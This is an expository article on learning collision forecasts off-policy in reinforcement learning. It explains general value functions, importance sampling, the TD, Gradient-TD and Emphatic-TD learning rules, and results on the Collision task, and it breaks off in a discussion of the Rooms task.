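# Learning to predict collisions from off-policy data

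## What it means to learn a collision forecast off-policy

Off-policy collision prediction is a technique from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from a stream of actions and their consequences. It forecasts whether a robot or car would collide with something if it behaved in one particular way, using data in which it mostly behaved in some other way. In the standard example, a robot near a wall learns to predict whether it would hit something if it kept driving forward, even though the robot usually turned away while gathering the data. Researchers are interested in the technique because learning the forecast directly would require many collisions, which would be too dangerous for a car even if a small robot with a bumper could survive them.

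Much of the groundwork comes from the University of Alberta. In *Horde*, Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) gave "If I keep moving, I will bump into something within a few seconds" as an example of everyday knowledge that formats such as differential equations express badly. They wanted a format that could express such knowledge and let a robot learn it from its own sensor data.

### The target policy and the behaviour policy

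Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the machine is in a state, which is everything about its situation that affects what happens next, such as its position, its speed and what is in front of it. It then takes an action, such as driving forward or turning away. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, one policy is to always drive forward, and another is to toss a coin at every step to choose between driving forward and turning away.

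Learning a collision forecast involves two policies. The target policy is the behaviour the forecast is about, here "always drive forward", and the behaviour policy is the one that produced the data. Learning is on-policy if the two are the same and off-policy if they differ. For example, data from a robot that turns away half the time is on-policy for predicting how often that robot crashes, but off-policy for predicting what would have happened if it had kept driving forward.

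The early case for off-policy learning was mainly about learning more from a robot's data, not about safety. A robot can behave in only one way at a time, but one might want to use its data to answer any number of questions. Sutton and colleagues point out that the robot's behaviour will match any given target policy only occasionally, and rarely for more than a few steps in a row. An on-policy learner could use only the stretches that match all the way to the outcome, while an off-policy learner can also use fragments that stop matching sooner, and so can work on many questions in parallel.

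Off-policy learning often happens while the robot is still driving and collecting data. Offline reinforcement learning is the stricter case in which the learner gets only a fixed dataset. These terms are used loosely. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that "off-policy", "batch" and "offline" can all describe programs that learn from data collected beforehand, and it reserves "offline" for the case where no more data is collected.

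*Offline Learning of Counterfactual Predictions for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes prediction, which estimates how much of a signal will follow under a given policy, from control, which seeks the action that would produce the most of that signal. A collision forecast is a prediction. Its policy, "always drive forward", is fixed in advance and is not a recommendation for how to drive.

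### Writing the question as a general value function

The usual forecast in reinforcement learning is a value. Suppose the machine receives a numerical reward R₁ on the next step, R₂ on the step after that, and so on. The return is the sum

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ, the discount, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later rewards. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return when the machine starts in that state and follows that policy. A value function assigns a value to every state.

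Nothing in this arithmetic requires R to be a reward. A general value function, or GVF, keeps the form of the sum and leaves its ingredients open. White (2015), in *Developing a predictive approach to knowledge*, a doctoral thesis from Alberta, defines it through the sum

G = Z₁ + γ₁Z₂ + γ₁γ₂Z₃ + …

Here Z is the cumulant, which can be any signal the robot can observe, and γ has become a continuation function: its value depends on the state the robot has just reached, so it can change from step to step. (White's name for it is the termination function, but the number is the same.) The GVF is the expected value of G from a given state when the actions follow a chosen target policy. To pose a question, then, one has to specify a policy, a cumulant and a continuation function. For the collision question they are:

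- **Target policy:** drive forward with probability 1 in every state.
- **Cumulant:** 1 on a step that brings contact, 0 on every other step.
- **Continuation:** 0 on contact, and a constant below 1 otherwise.

White posed the question in this form on an iRobot Create, a small wheeled robot based on the Roomba vacuum cleaner. The front bumper signaled contact, and the constant was 0.8.

The zero in the last line stops the sum at the first contact, which keeps the forecast between 0 and 1. If the continuation stayed at 0.9 on contact and the robot kept pressing its bumper against the wall, the cumulant would be 1 on every step and the sum would be 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10. The forecast would then measure how long the robot spends against walls. The ending described by the continuation function is hypothetical, so the real robot can back off and keep driving after contact.

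Changing the cumulant changes what is predicted, even when the target policy stays the same. Sutton and colleagues also had a robot predict how long it would take to reach an obstacle if it drove straight ahead. They set the cumulant to 1 on every step, and the continuation to 1 until a proximity sensor passed a threshold and 0 from then on, so the sum counts the steps until that point.

### How to read the number

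If the discount constant is 0.9, the forecast is 1 when a crash is certain on the next step, because no discount applies yet. If the crash is certain to come k steps after that, the forecast is 0.9^k, so a delay of three steps lowers it to 0.729. When the crash is uncertain, the forecast is the average of these values, weighted by their probabilities.

The number therefore combines how likely a crash is with how soon it would come. A forecast of 0.5 could mean an even chance of hitting something on the next step and no danger after that, or a certain crash between six and seven steps after the next one. The number alone does not distinguish these cases, so anyone who treats it as a plain crash probability will misread it.

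We can also treat 1 − γ as the chance, at each step without a collision, that the forecast period ends. The forecast is then the probability of a collision before the period ends. *General Value Function Networks* (2018) uses this reading to turn a discount into a horizon. The period lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, which is 10 steps for a discount of 0.9. White's discount of 0.8 gives five steps, and since each step on the Create lasted about half a second, the horizon was roughly 2.5 seconds.

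The horizon is an average, so crashes beyond it still count. With a discount of 0.9, a certain crash contributes 0.35 if it comes ten steps after the next step, and 0.12 if it comes twenty steps after. A discount of 0.99 lengthens the average horizon to 100 steps, but the forecast then hardly distinguishes an emergency from a wall some way off, because a certain crash ten steps after the next step contributes 0.90 and an immediate one contributes 1.

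### The Collision task

A toy problem with eight states can illustrate most of what it means to learn a collision forecast off-policy. *An Empirical Comparison of Off-policy Prediction Learning Algorithms on the Collision Task* (Ghiassian and Sutton, 2021) describes a vehicle on a straight track that leads to an obstacle. Each run, called an episode, starts in one of the first four states, chosen with equal probability. In those states the vehicle can only go forward, while in the last four it can go forward or turn away. Going forward always moves it to the next state, except in state 8, where it causes a crash and ends the episode. Turning away also ends the episode. The crash gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0.

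The target policy always goes forward. The behaviour policy goes forward or turns away with probability 1/2 each wherever both actions are available. A vehicle following the target policy is certain to crash, so the value of a state depends only on when it crashes. With a discount of 0.9, the true value of state s is 0.9^(8−s).

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
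| True value, always forward | 0.478 | 0.531 | 0.590 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1 |
| Value of the behaviour policy itself | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.041 | 0.046 | 0.101 | 0.225 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the behaviour policy crashes | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The lower two rows are not part of Ghiassian and Sutton's task, but they follow from its rules and show why learning off-policy is difficult here. From state 5, the behaviour policy crashes only if it chooses forward four times in a row, which happens one time in sixteen. Averaging the outcomes in the data would therefore give 0.046 for state 5, while the correct forecast is 0.729. Off-policy learning rules correct this error by giving more weight to the steps on which the vehicle did what the target policy would have done.

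The task would be easy if the learner could store the eight values in a table. Real robots have too many states for a table, so they use function approximation, which computes forecasts from features that many states share. Ghiassian and Sutton imitate this by describing each state with six binary features, of which a random three are 1 and the rest are 0. The forecast is a weighted sum of these features. With only six weights for eight states, correcting the forecast in one state changes the forecasts in others, and in general no choice of weights gets all eight values exactly right.

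*Online Off-policy Prediction* (Ghiassian, Patterson and colleagues, 2018) uses an earlier version of the problem that differs only in the second action. That action, called "retreat", sends the vehicle back to one of the first four states at random without ending the episode. The true values are the same in both versions because the target policy never takes that action.

### The proposal: fewer collisions

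A learner can improve its collision forecast even from an approach that the vehicle breaks off, because the values of neighbouring states depend on each other. Under the target policy, the value of a state equals the expected cumulant on the next step plus the continuation times the value of the next state. In the corridor, the value of state 6 is therefore 0.9 times the value of state 7. A vehicle that drives from 6 to 7 and then turns away without crashing still provides evidence for that relation. Bootstrapping means updating one state's forecast from the next state's forecast before the outcome is known.

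The last link has no such substitute, because only a crash reveals that moving forward from state 8 gives a signal of 1. Off-policy learning generally requires coverage, which means that in every state the behaviour policy visits, it must sometimes take each action that the target policy would take. A vehicle that always turned away in state 8 would violate this requirement, and its data would contain nothing about what happens when it moves forward from there. Off-policy learning from the robot's own experience can therefore make crashes rarer on this task, but it still requires some.

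Ghiassian and colleagues presented the problem in 2018 as a model of an important practical use. Their robot drives towards the wall but retreats most of the time, and it learns from these "partial executions" of the target policy. They wrote that this allows learning about dangerous situations "without needing to frequently encounter these situations". In 2021, Ghiassian and Sutton gave two examples from driving, which were leaving a parallel parking spot without hitting the car in front and learning how close one can get to other cars. They wrote that if such problems can be treated off-policy, solutions can "potentially be learned with fewer collisions".

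They did not say what they were comparing against when they claimed fewer collisions. Learning off-policy does involve fewer collisions per episode, since the behaviour policy crashes in one episode out of sixteen and the target policy would crash in every one. It is a much stronger claim that learning off-policy takes fewer collisions to reach an equally accurate forecast. Their experiment could not settle that, because it compared learning algorithms by how much each learned from the same number of collisions.

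### How this differs from accident anticipation on dashcam video

A larger literature on driving also forecasts collisions, but it addresses a different problem. In accident anticipation, a model watches dashcam video and raises an alert when its risk score passes a threshold. *Observe Before You Alert* (2026) traces the field's early work to collections of clips such as DAD and DADA-2000, which focus on whether and when a crash occurs. Training is supervised, meaning every example comes with its correct answer. *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier methods labelled every frame of a video 1 if the video contained an accident and 0 if it did not. Its own model outputs a separate score for each moment from 0.1 to 2 seconds ahead, and only the moment of the actual accident is labelled 1.

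Under either scheme, the label records what happened given how the driver actually drove, so in reinforcement learning terms these forecasts are on-policy. The same is true of more elaborate models. *FLaRA* (Caselli, Trinci and colleagues, 2026) first predicts how the scene will develop and then classifies the predicted scene, but it predicts from the observed frames and not from a specified way of driving.

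A model trained in the dashcam manner on the corridor would learn something like the bottom row of the table above, and would put the risk in state 5 at 1/16. Its scores would be lower the more reliably the recorded drivers avoided crashes. That may well be the right behaviour for an alert system. Zhao and colleagues regard more than one false alarm a minute as unacceptable, and a forecast of what would happen if the car drove straight on would be high behind every queue at a red light. But the same low score would mislead a machine that has to decide whether to turn, because the score is low only because drivers in that position do turn.

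*BADAS* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2025) is a partial exception to this contrast. It defines its forecast as the probability that the recording car will be in a collision within a fixed time, given the frames so far, but it also labels as positive the near-collisions that a driver escaped by an emergency manoeuvre. Those labels include a judgement about what would have happened without the manoeuvre. They cover only emergencies, however, so turning away early and calmly still counts as safe driving. The model also receives the judgement in the label, whereas an off-policy learner has to infer it from other occasions on which the vehicle kept going.

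## How the learning rules correct for the difference between two policies

In the corridor of the Collision task, a vehicle has to learn that state 5 is worth 0.729 from data in which only one in sixteen visits to that state ends in a crash. The learning rules build on importance sampling, a statistical method that estimates an average under one set of probabilities from samples drawn under another.

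### The importance sampling ratio

Take a single state. Write π(a) for the probability that the target policy takes action a there, and b(a) for the behaviour policy's probability of the same action. Suppose we want the average, under the target policy, of some quantity X that depends on the action. This average is the sum of π(a)X(a) over the available actions. Multiplying and dividing each term by b(a) leaves the sum unchanged:

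Σ π(a) X(a) = Σ b(a) × [π(a) / b(a)] × X(a)

The right-hand side is an average under the behaviour policy, so the robot can estimate it from its own data by weighting each sample by the term in brackets, which is the importance sampling ratio, ρ. The derivation requires coverage, meaning that b(a) must be above zero wherever π(a) is, because the ratio is otherwise undefined.

In the first four states of the corridor, both policies always go forward, so the ratio is 1. In the last four, driving forward has a ratio of 1/0.5 = 2 and turning away has a ratio of 0/0.5 = 0. In state 8, half the vehicles crash and half turn away, so the plain average of their outcomes is 0.5. Multiplying each outcome by its ratio before averaging gives 0.5 × (2 × 1) + 0.5 × (0 × 0) = 1, which is the true value.

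Computing ρ requires the probability of each action under b. This probability is known exactly for a robot that chooses its actions by tossing a coin, but a recording of a human driver shows only which actions the driver took, not how probable they were.

### Off-policy TD(λ)

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is the family of methods that learn by bootstrapping. Its basic off-policy version, off-policy TD(λ), makes three calculations after every step. Ghiassian and Sutton give them as follows:

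- **Error:** δ = R + γV(S′) − V(S)
- **Trace:** z ← ρ(γλz + x)
- **Weights:** w ← w + αδz

Here S is the state the vehicle has just left and S′ is the one it has reached. V is the current forecast, the sum of the state's features x, each multiplied by its weight in w. The error δ is the difference between the forecast for S and a new estimate, the signal R plus the discounted forecast for S′. If the episode has ended, the forecast for S′ is set to zero. The step size α sets how far each error moves the weights.

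The eligibility trace z holds one number per weight and determines which weights the error changes. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how slowly the trace fades. With λ = 0, an error changes only the forecast for the state just left. With λ = 1, it also changes the forecasts for all earlier states in the episode, with each change discounted by the state's distance and multiplied by the ratios of the steps in between.

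### One crash, worked by hand

Suppose each state of the corridor has its own weight, all weights start at zero, the discount is 0.9 and the step size is 0.1.

When λ = 0, every error is zero until the first crash, so no values change. When the vehicle crashes from state 8, the error is 1 and the ratio is 2, so the value of state 8 rises to 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2. The next time a vehicle drives from state 7 to state 8, the error is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0 = 0.18, and the value of state 7 rises to 0.1 × 0.18 × 2 = 0.036. If a vehicle turns away, the ratio is 0 and no values change on that step.

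The crash's effect on the predictions therefore moves back one state per episode, and the prediction for state 5 cannot change until at least three episodes after the crash. Those later episodes do not have to end in a crash, because an approach that the vehicle breaks off can also carry the effect back.

If λ is 1 instead for the first crash, the trace of state 5 is 2 when the vehicle leaves that state. Each further step forward multiplies the trace by 2 × 0.9, so it reaches 16 × 0.729 = 11.66 by the time of the crash. The crash has an error of 1, and the value of state 5 rises from 0 to about 1.17.

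| State | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1 |
| After the first crash, λ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| After the first crash, λ = 1 | 1.166 | 0.648 | 0.360 | 0.200 |

This forecast cannot exceed 1, so a value of 1.17 is impossible, but the rule is still correct on average. A vehicle in state 5 goes on to crash one time in sixteen, and 11.66 divided by 16 is 0.729. However, at this stage each visit to state 5 yields an estimate of either 11.66 or 0, with a standard deviation of about 2.8, nearly four times the value we are trying to learn. A vehicle that always drove forward would produce an estimate of exactly 0.729 every time.

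A smaller step size shrinks the jumps but slows the rest of the learning. With α = 0.01, the first crash would raise the prediction for state 5 to a harmless 0.12, but the prediction for state 8 to only 0.02.

A more cautious behaviour policy crashes less often, and each crash also becomes a noisier source of information. If the vehicle went forward only one time in ten in each of the last four states, each ratio would be 10, and the product of the four ratios would be 10,000 instead of 16.

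It was unclear for some time how much the variance matters in practice. In 2018, Ghiassian and colleagues called the concern about it a hypothesis because they knew of no concrete demonstration. In a doctoral thesis also called *Online Off-policy Prediction*, Ghiassian (2022) then compared algorithms on a gridworld with deliberately large ratios and found that the variance strongly affected how well they learned.

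### Why the forecasts can diverge

Setting λ to 0 keeps the ratios from multiplying, but the learner then depends entirely on its own forecasts for the next states. This is safe when each state has its own weight. When states share weights, correcting one forecast also changes the forecast used as its target, and the error can grow.

Ghiassian and Sutton illustrate this with two states and a single weight w. The forecast is w in one state and 2w in the other. All signals are zero and the discount is 1, so the correct weight is 0. Suppose w is 10, the step size is 0.5, and the vehicle moves from the w state to the 2w state. The error is 20 − 10 = 10, and w rises to 15. If the vehicle keeps making this move, w rises to 22.5, then 33.75, and so on without limit.

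With on-policy data, the weight cannot keep growing. The vehicle must leave the 2w state as often as it enters it, and when it returns to the w state, the error is w − 2w, which lowers the weight. With off-policy data, the vehicle may usually leave the 2w state by an action that the target policy would never take. Such a step has a ratio of 0, so it does not lower the weight.

The ratios do not prevent this because they correct only for which action the vehicle took in a state, not for how often the data contain that state. Ghiassian and colleagues emphasise this distinction. In the corridor, the behaviour policy reaches state 8 in one episode out of eight, while the target policy would reach it in every episode.

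Leemon Baird published the classic counterexample in 1995. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a layout in which five outer states all lead to one inner state under the target policy, while the data sample all six states equally. The six forecasts share a weight that counts double in the inner state, so most updates resemble the move from w to 2w, and the weights grow without bound. Weights can diverge even when they start close to the right answer. In a two-state example from *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the correct forecast is zero everywhere and the features can represent it exactly, yet any nonzero starting weight moves away from zero exponentially.

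Sutton and Barto's textbook calls the combination of bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation the "deadly triad". According to the *Survey*, any two of the three are safe together. It gives the example of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that used bootstrapping and function approximation but learned from its own play. The rule is a good guide when the forecast is a weighted sum of fixed features, but TD learning with a neural network can diverge even on on-policy data.

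Off-policy TD(λ) can diverge, but it learns on the Collision task if the step size is not too large. It is also safe from divergence in some special cases. *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) concerns systems whose motion looks statistically the same forwards and backwards in time, which excludes a vehicle that approaches a wall and never backs up.

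Setting λ to 1 avoids divergence by removing bootstrapping, but it brings back the full product of the ratios. Least-squares TD also avoids divergence, by solving for the weights directly from accumulated statistics. Its computation grows with the square of the number of weights, so it is practical for six weights but not for millions. The methods below keep bootstrapping and require little computation.

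### Gradient-TD: a second set of weights

Gradient-TD methods adjust the weights to reduce a chosen measure of how wrong the forecasts are. An obvious measure is the Bellman error, which is the average TD error in each state under the target policy, squared and then averaged over states. Baird proposed minimising it, but estimating its gradient generally requires two independent samples of what happens next from the same state, and a robot gets only one sample from each moment of driving.

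Gradient-TD instead minimises the *projected* Bellman error, which counts only the part of the error that the features can represent. It avoids the need for two samples by learning a second weight vector, h, which predicts the TD error from the features. The error and the trace stay as they were, and GTD(λ), a standard member of the family, then makes two updates:

- **Second weights:** h ← h + α_h[δz − (h·x)x]
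- **Forecast weights:** w ← w + αδz − αγ(1 − λ)(h·z)x′

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and x′ stands for the features of the next state. The update to w begins with the ordinary TD update, and the last term is the correction.

In the two-state example with λ = 0, suppose the vehicle keeps moving from the state with forecast w to the one with forecast 2w, and h has settled at the current error, 10. The TD part still adds 5 to the weight, but the correction subtracts 0.5 × 10 × 2 = 10. As a result, w falls from 10 to 5, whereas without the correction it rose to 15. The correction accounts for the fact that raising w raises the next state's forecast by twice as much as the current state's.

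The extra weights, h, add a second step size to tune, and h should generally learn faster than w so that its estimate keeps up. A variant called TDRC uses the same step size for both sets of weights and pulls h towards zero, which keeps the correction small. In Ghiassian's thesis, TDRC performed as well as off-policy TD where off-policy TD worked, and remained stable where off-policy TD diverged.

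With suitable step sizes, the weights in this family of methods are guaranteed to converge when the forecast is linear in fixed features. For a long time, proofs for the versions with eligibility traces had to assume an extra step that forces the weights back into a bounded region, because the product of the ratios can grow without limit and so can the trace. In *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved that GTD(λ), which they call TDC(λ), converges with probability 1 without that step. Their proof applies to finite sets of states and actions, provided that the behaviour policy gives every action some chance in every state. Their main idea was to bound the fast-learning weights by the largest value that the slow-learning weights had reached so far.

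The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so we cannot use it to calculate how many steps or crashes the learner needs. Convergence also does not guarantee an accurate forecast. Zico Kolter showed in 2011 that when the two policies differ enough, the weights that minimise the projected error can be arbitrarily worse than the best weights available.

### Emphatic-TD: changing how much each state counts

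Emphatic-TD deals with the visiting frequencies directly. It gives more weight to updates in states that the target policy would reach often but the data contain rarely. To do so it keeps one more number, the follow-on trace F, which starts at 1 in each episode:

- **Follow-on trace:** F ← ρ₋γF + 1, where ρ₋ is the ratio from the previous step
- **Emphasis:** M = λ + (1 − λ)F
- **Eligibility trace:** z ← ρ(γλz + Mx)

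The error and the update to w are the same as in off-policy TD(λ). The table below shows how F changes in the corridor when an episode starts in state 4.

| State | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the vehicle gets there | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| F on arrival | 1.90 | 4.42 | 8.96 | 17.12 |
| Chance × F | 1.90 | 2.21 | 2.24 | 2.14 |

The vehicle reaches state 8 only an eighth as often as state 5, but multiplying by F makes the two states count about equally. In the two-state example, the same mechanism gives extra weight to the rare times the vehicle leaves the 2w state as the target policy would, and these are the updates that pull w down.

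Emphatic-TD converges with probability 1 for linear forecasts, using only one weight vector and one step size. It also avoids Kolter's problem, because the error of its final forecast is bounded. High variance is again a drawback. With λ = 0, the crash update in state 8 has a weight of 2 × 17.12 = 34, so a step size of 0.1 would raise that state's value from 0 to 3.4. Ghiassian's thesis reports that Emphatic-TD tended to reach lower final errors than other methods but learned poorly when the products of ratios were large. Another algorithm in the thesis, which keeps the step size as large as possible and lowers it only when necessary, made Emphatic-TD much faster.

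A variant called Emphatic TD(λ, β) replaces γ in the formula for F with a smaller number β, so that F grows more slowly. At β = 0 the variant is the same as off-policy TD(λ), and it loses its guarantee at some value of β between γ and 0. *Consistent Emphatic Temporal-Difference Learning* (He, 2023) points out that this value depends on the problem and is hard to determine.

He's paper focuses mainly on a different weakness of Emphatic-TD, which is that it does not settle on the same forecast as on-policy TD. In a two-state test, their final errors were about 1.25 and 1.16, respectively. Weighting each update by the product of all the ratios since the start would remove the difference, but the variance makes that method barely usable. The paper's alternative uses a modified follow-on trace whose bias fades over time. It reached the lowest error faster than the other methods on a harder, high-variance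 task.

### Limiting the effect of the ratios

V-trace, Tree Backup and ABTD address the variance and leave the risk of divergence where it was. They are easiest to compare if we rewrite off-policy TD(λ) in an equivalent form, with the current ratio in the weight update and the previous one in the trace:

- **Trace:** z ← γλρ₋z + x
- **Weights:** w ← w + αρδz

V-trace, in the simplified version that Ghiassian and Sutton tested, replaces ρ₋ in the trace with the smaller of ρ₋ and 1, so the ratios in the trace can't multiply into large numbers. With λ = 1, state 5's trace at the moment of the crash is 0.729 instead of 5.83, and the last ratio doubles its effect. The first crash therefore raises the prediction for state 5 to 0.146 instead of 1.17.

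Capping a ratio has the same effect as using a smaller λ on that step. In the last four states of the corridor, the effective λ falls from 1 to 0.5, so the learner relies more on its predictions for the next states. With one weight per state, it still learns the correct values, but it needs more episodes for outcomes to affect the predictions for earlier states.

Tree Backup replaces ρ₋ with the target policy's probability of the previous action, and ABTD multiplies that probability by an adjustable factor. In the corridor, the target policy's probabilities are all 0 or 1, so V-trace and Tree Backup have identical traces, and ABTD's setting ζ acts like a λ of 2ζ, up to a maximum of 1. The Collision task therefore cannot show which of the three methods is best.

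None of these methods has a general convergence guarantee with function approximation. In Ghiassian's experiments, V-trace and off-policy TD both diverged on Baird's counterexample. Adding a gradient correction restores convergence but requires a second weight vector.

### What changes with neural networks

The guarantees above assume fixed features, but a neural network learns its features during training. Researchers have mostly accepted the risk. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that deep Q-learning, a widely used method for learning to act, has all three parts of the triad.

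Researchers have made some theoretical progress with simpler versions. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a provably stable form of Q-learning with linear features. It computes its next-state forecasts from a lagging copy of the weights and limits how large those forecasts can get. The amount of data it needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes about four times as much data, and some error from the limited features remains. In general, Q-learning with function approximation is still not fully understood.

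In 2018, Ghiassian and colleagues could cite no successful use of gradient-TD on any large-scale problem. Later work extended it to neural networks, but only with one-step updates, which are slow to spread information about an outcome to earlier predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (Elelimy, Daley and colleagues, 2025) added eligibility traces. A second learned function, which may be a network of its own, replaces h, and the best-performing version uses the same pull towards zero as TDRC.

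Elelimy and colleagues tested two algorithms built on this idea. Gradient PPO, a modification of a standard method for training policies, clearly beat the original on two simulated walking tasks and roughly matched it on two others. QRC(λ) beat both competitors on all five simplified Atari games. It updates after every step and needs no stored data, so they suggest it could suit mobile robots.

Neither result is much evidence about how well these methods would forecast collisions. Gradient PPO learns from on-policy stretches of data because importance sampling ratios can add enough variance to harm performance. QRC(λ) resets its traces whenever the program takes an action other than the one with the highest current estimated value, so it never multiplies ratios over a long stretch of mismatched behaviour. A robot that usually turns away, but has to forecast what would happen if it never did,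 would face a much larger mismatch than either experiment tested. Also, no one has yet proved that TDC converges with a neural network.

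## What the Collision task showed

Ghiassian and Sutton ran eleven of these algorithms on the Collision task to find out which learned the forecast fastest and most accurately. They were off-policy TD(λ), V-trace, Tree Backup, ABTD, both versions of Emphatic-TD and five Gradient-TD methods. The Gradient-TD methods were GTD, TDRC, GTD2 (which estimates the same gradient differently), Proximal GTD2 (which makes two updates per step) and HTD (which becomes ordinary TD when the two policies agree).

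A run consisted of 20,000 steps of driving under the coin-tossing behaviour policy. An approach to the obstacle lasted 4.4 steps on average, so a run contained about 4,600 approaches and 290 crashes. Ghiassian and Sutton generated 50 runs, each with new random features, and trained every algorithm on the same runs. All forecasts started at zero. They tried 19 step sizes and 12 values of λ. Including the extra settings that some algorithms need, they tested about 20,000 combinations.

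### What the error measures

The error compares the learned forecast V(s) with the true value v(s) in every state:

Error = √( Σ μ(s) [V(s) − v(s)]² )

Here μ(s) is the share of time steps that the behaviour policy spends in state s. The 2021 paper prints the formula without the square root, but the errors it reports include it. Ghiassian's thesis labels the same charts with the root. Also, the paper gives a starting error of about 0.7, and predicting zero in every state gives an error of 0.69 with the root and 0.47 without it.

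Ghiassian and Sutton averaged this error over all 20,000 steps and all 50 runs, so a low score requires both fast learning and an accurate final forecast. Even the best possible weights for the six features leave an error of about 0.05.

Because the measure is weighted by μ, errors in the most dangerous state count for little. The vehicle spends 23% of its time in state 5 but only 3% in state 8. A forecast of 0.7 instead of 1 for state 8, with every other state exactly right, would have an error of only 0.05.

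Forecasts can also reduce this error a lot just by getting the general level right. A forecast of 0.68 in every state would have an error of 0.12, although it would not show which states are closer to a crash. In an example that Ghiassian and Sutton plot, the forecasts first rise and only later slope upwards towards the obstacle. Most of the fall in error from 0.69 can therefore come before the forecasts help to tell states near the obstacle from those far away.

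### Three tiers

| Algorithms | Lowest average error | Lowest average error with λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Emphatic TD(λ), Emphatic TD(λ, β) | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Off-policy TD(λ), GTD, GTD2, HTD, TDRC, Proximal GTD2 | 0.1 | 0.32 (lower for Proximal GTD2) |
| Tree Backup, V-trace, ABTD | 0.16 | 0.32 |

All these figures are approximate. For the emphatic methods with λ = 0, the paper gives 0.15 in one passage and about 0.1 elsewhere, but by either figure these methods performed much better than most other algorithms.

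Eight algorithms reached the lowest error, and the emphatic methods ranked at the top because they were easier to tune. Their error hardly depended on λ, and their best step size stayed about the same when λ changed. Off-policy TD(λ) was not hard to tune either. With λ = 1, its error stayed near 0.1 across step sizes spanning four or five powers of two.

Convergence guarantees made little difference here. GTD is guaranteed to converge and off-policy TD is not, yet they reached the same error, even though GTD had fifteen times as many combinations of settings to choose from. Ghiassian and Sutton found TDRC the easiest Gradient-TD method to use, because its second step size doesn't need to be tuned separately. Proximal GTD2 reached the lowest error of the Gradient-TD methods when λ = 0, but in some cases its error fell and then rose again.

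Tree Backup, V-trace and ABTD did worse because limiting the ratios holds their effective λ to 0.5 in the last four states, and on this task a higher λ gave a lower error. The limits are meant to control variance, which was modest even without them.

All of these scores use the best settings, chosen afterwards by comparing the forecasts with the true values. Someone training a real robot would not have the true values, so the lowest-error column understates the practical value of an algorithm that works over a wide range of settings.

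### Why bootstrapping hurt

Every algorithm did better with λ = 1 than with λ = 0, though the emphatic methods did only slightly better. One reason is that learning is faster with λ = 1, because a crash affects the forecasts for all earlier states in the episode at once. The choice of λ also changes the forecast that the algorithm eventually converges to.

If the vehicle had to use a single number as its forecast for all eight states, the best choice would be 0.68, the average true value. On average, the vehicle visits the first seven states a total of 4.25 times per approach, and state 8 only 0.125 times.

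With λ = 0, every visit to one of the first seven states pulls c towards 0.9c, which is the discounted forecast for the next state. Only visits to state 8 pull it up towards 1. The two pulls balance when

4.25 × 0.1c = 0.125 × (1 − c)

which gives c = 0.23, about a third of the right level. The equations for the first seven states only say how neighbouring forecasts relate to each other, and a forecast of zero everywhere would satisfy them perfectly. State 8 alone fixes the level, and the data contain very little of it.

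With λ = 1, the target in each state is the discounted outcome itself, corrected by the ratios. These targets are right on average, so c settles at 0.68. More generally, off-policy TD with λ = 1 aims to minimise the same error that Ghiassian and Sutton measured.

Emphatic-TD reaches the same answer with λ = 0 by giving state 8 more weight. It multiplies each visit by the follow-on trace F, which gives the first seven states a total weight of 14.07 in an average approach and state 8 a weight of 2.97. The balance becomes 14.07 × 0.1c = 2.97 × (1 − c), so c is again 0.68.

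Six weights give the algorithms more freedom than one, so we should expect a smaller gap than in this example. If each state had its own weight, there would be no gap, because all eight equations could hold at once.

### The 2018 version

The 2018 version of the task, in which the vehicle retreats to the early states instead of turning away, is the same problem for most of the algorithms. Retreating has a ratio of 0, so it clears the eligibility trace and leaves the forecast unchanged, just as turning away does. The vehicle also spends the same share of its time in each state. HTD is an exception because it keeps an additional trace that ignores the ratios.

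Ghiassian and colleagues also measured the error over just the last 200 of the 20,000 steps, which distinguishes slow learning from settling on a poor forecast. With λ = 0, Emphatic-TD finished with an error of almost 0.1. GTD and off-policy TD finished at about 0.3, worse than the 0.12 from forecasting 0.68 everywhere, so slow learning was not their only problem. With λ = 0.9, these algorithms performed similarly.

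The 2018 experiments also tested where to apply the ratio ρ. The usual rule multiplies the whole TD error by ρ. Some papers multiply only the new estimate, which gives an error of ρ(R + γV(S′)) − V(S). Both are right on average. After a retreat, the usual rule changes nothing, but the alternative pushes the forecast for that state towards zero, and later forward steps have to raise it again. With the alternative, results varied more between runs and most of the algorithms had a higher final error.

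### What happens when the ratios get large

In *An Empirical Comparison of Off-policy Prediction Learning Algorithms in the Four Rooms Environment*, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021) tested the same eleven algorithms on two tasks that have much larger ratios and don't involve collisions. The Rooms task is a grid of 104 states, with four rooms connected by four hallways. The behaviour policy moves in a random direction at every step. Each of eight target policies takes a shortest path to one of the two hallways of its room, and the algorithms predict how soon that path would reach the hallway.

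When only one direction lies on a shortest path, moving that way has a ratio of 1/0.25 = 4. When two directions are equally good, each has a ratio of 2. A path with two steps of ratio 2 and six steps of ratio 4 has a product of 2^14, or 16,384.

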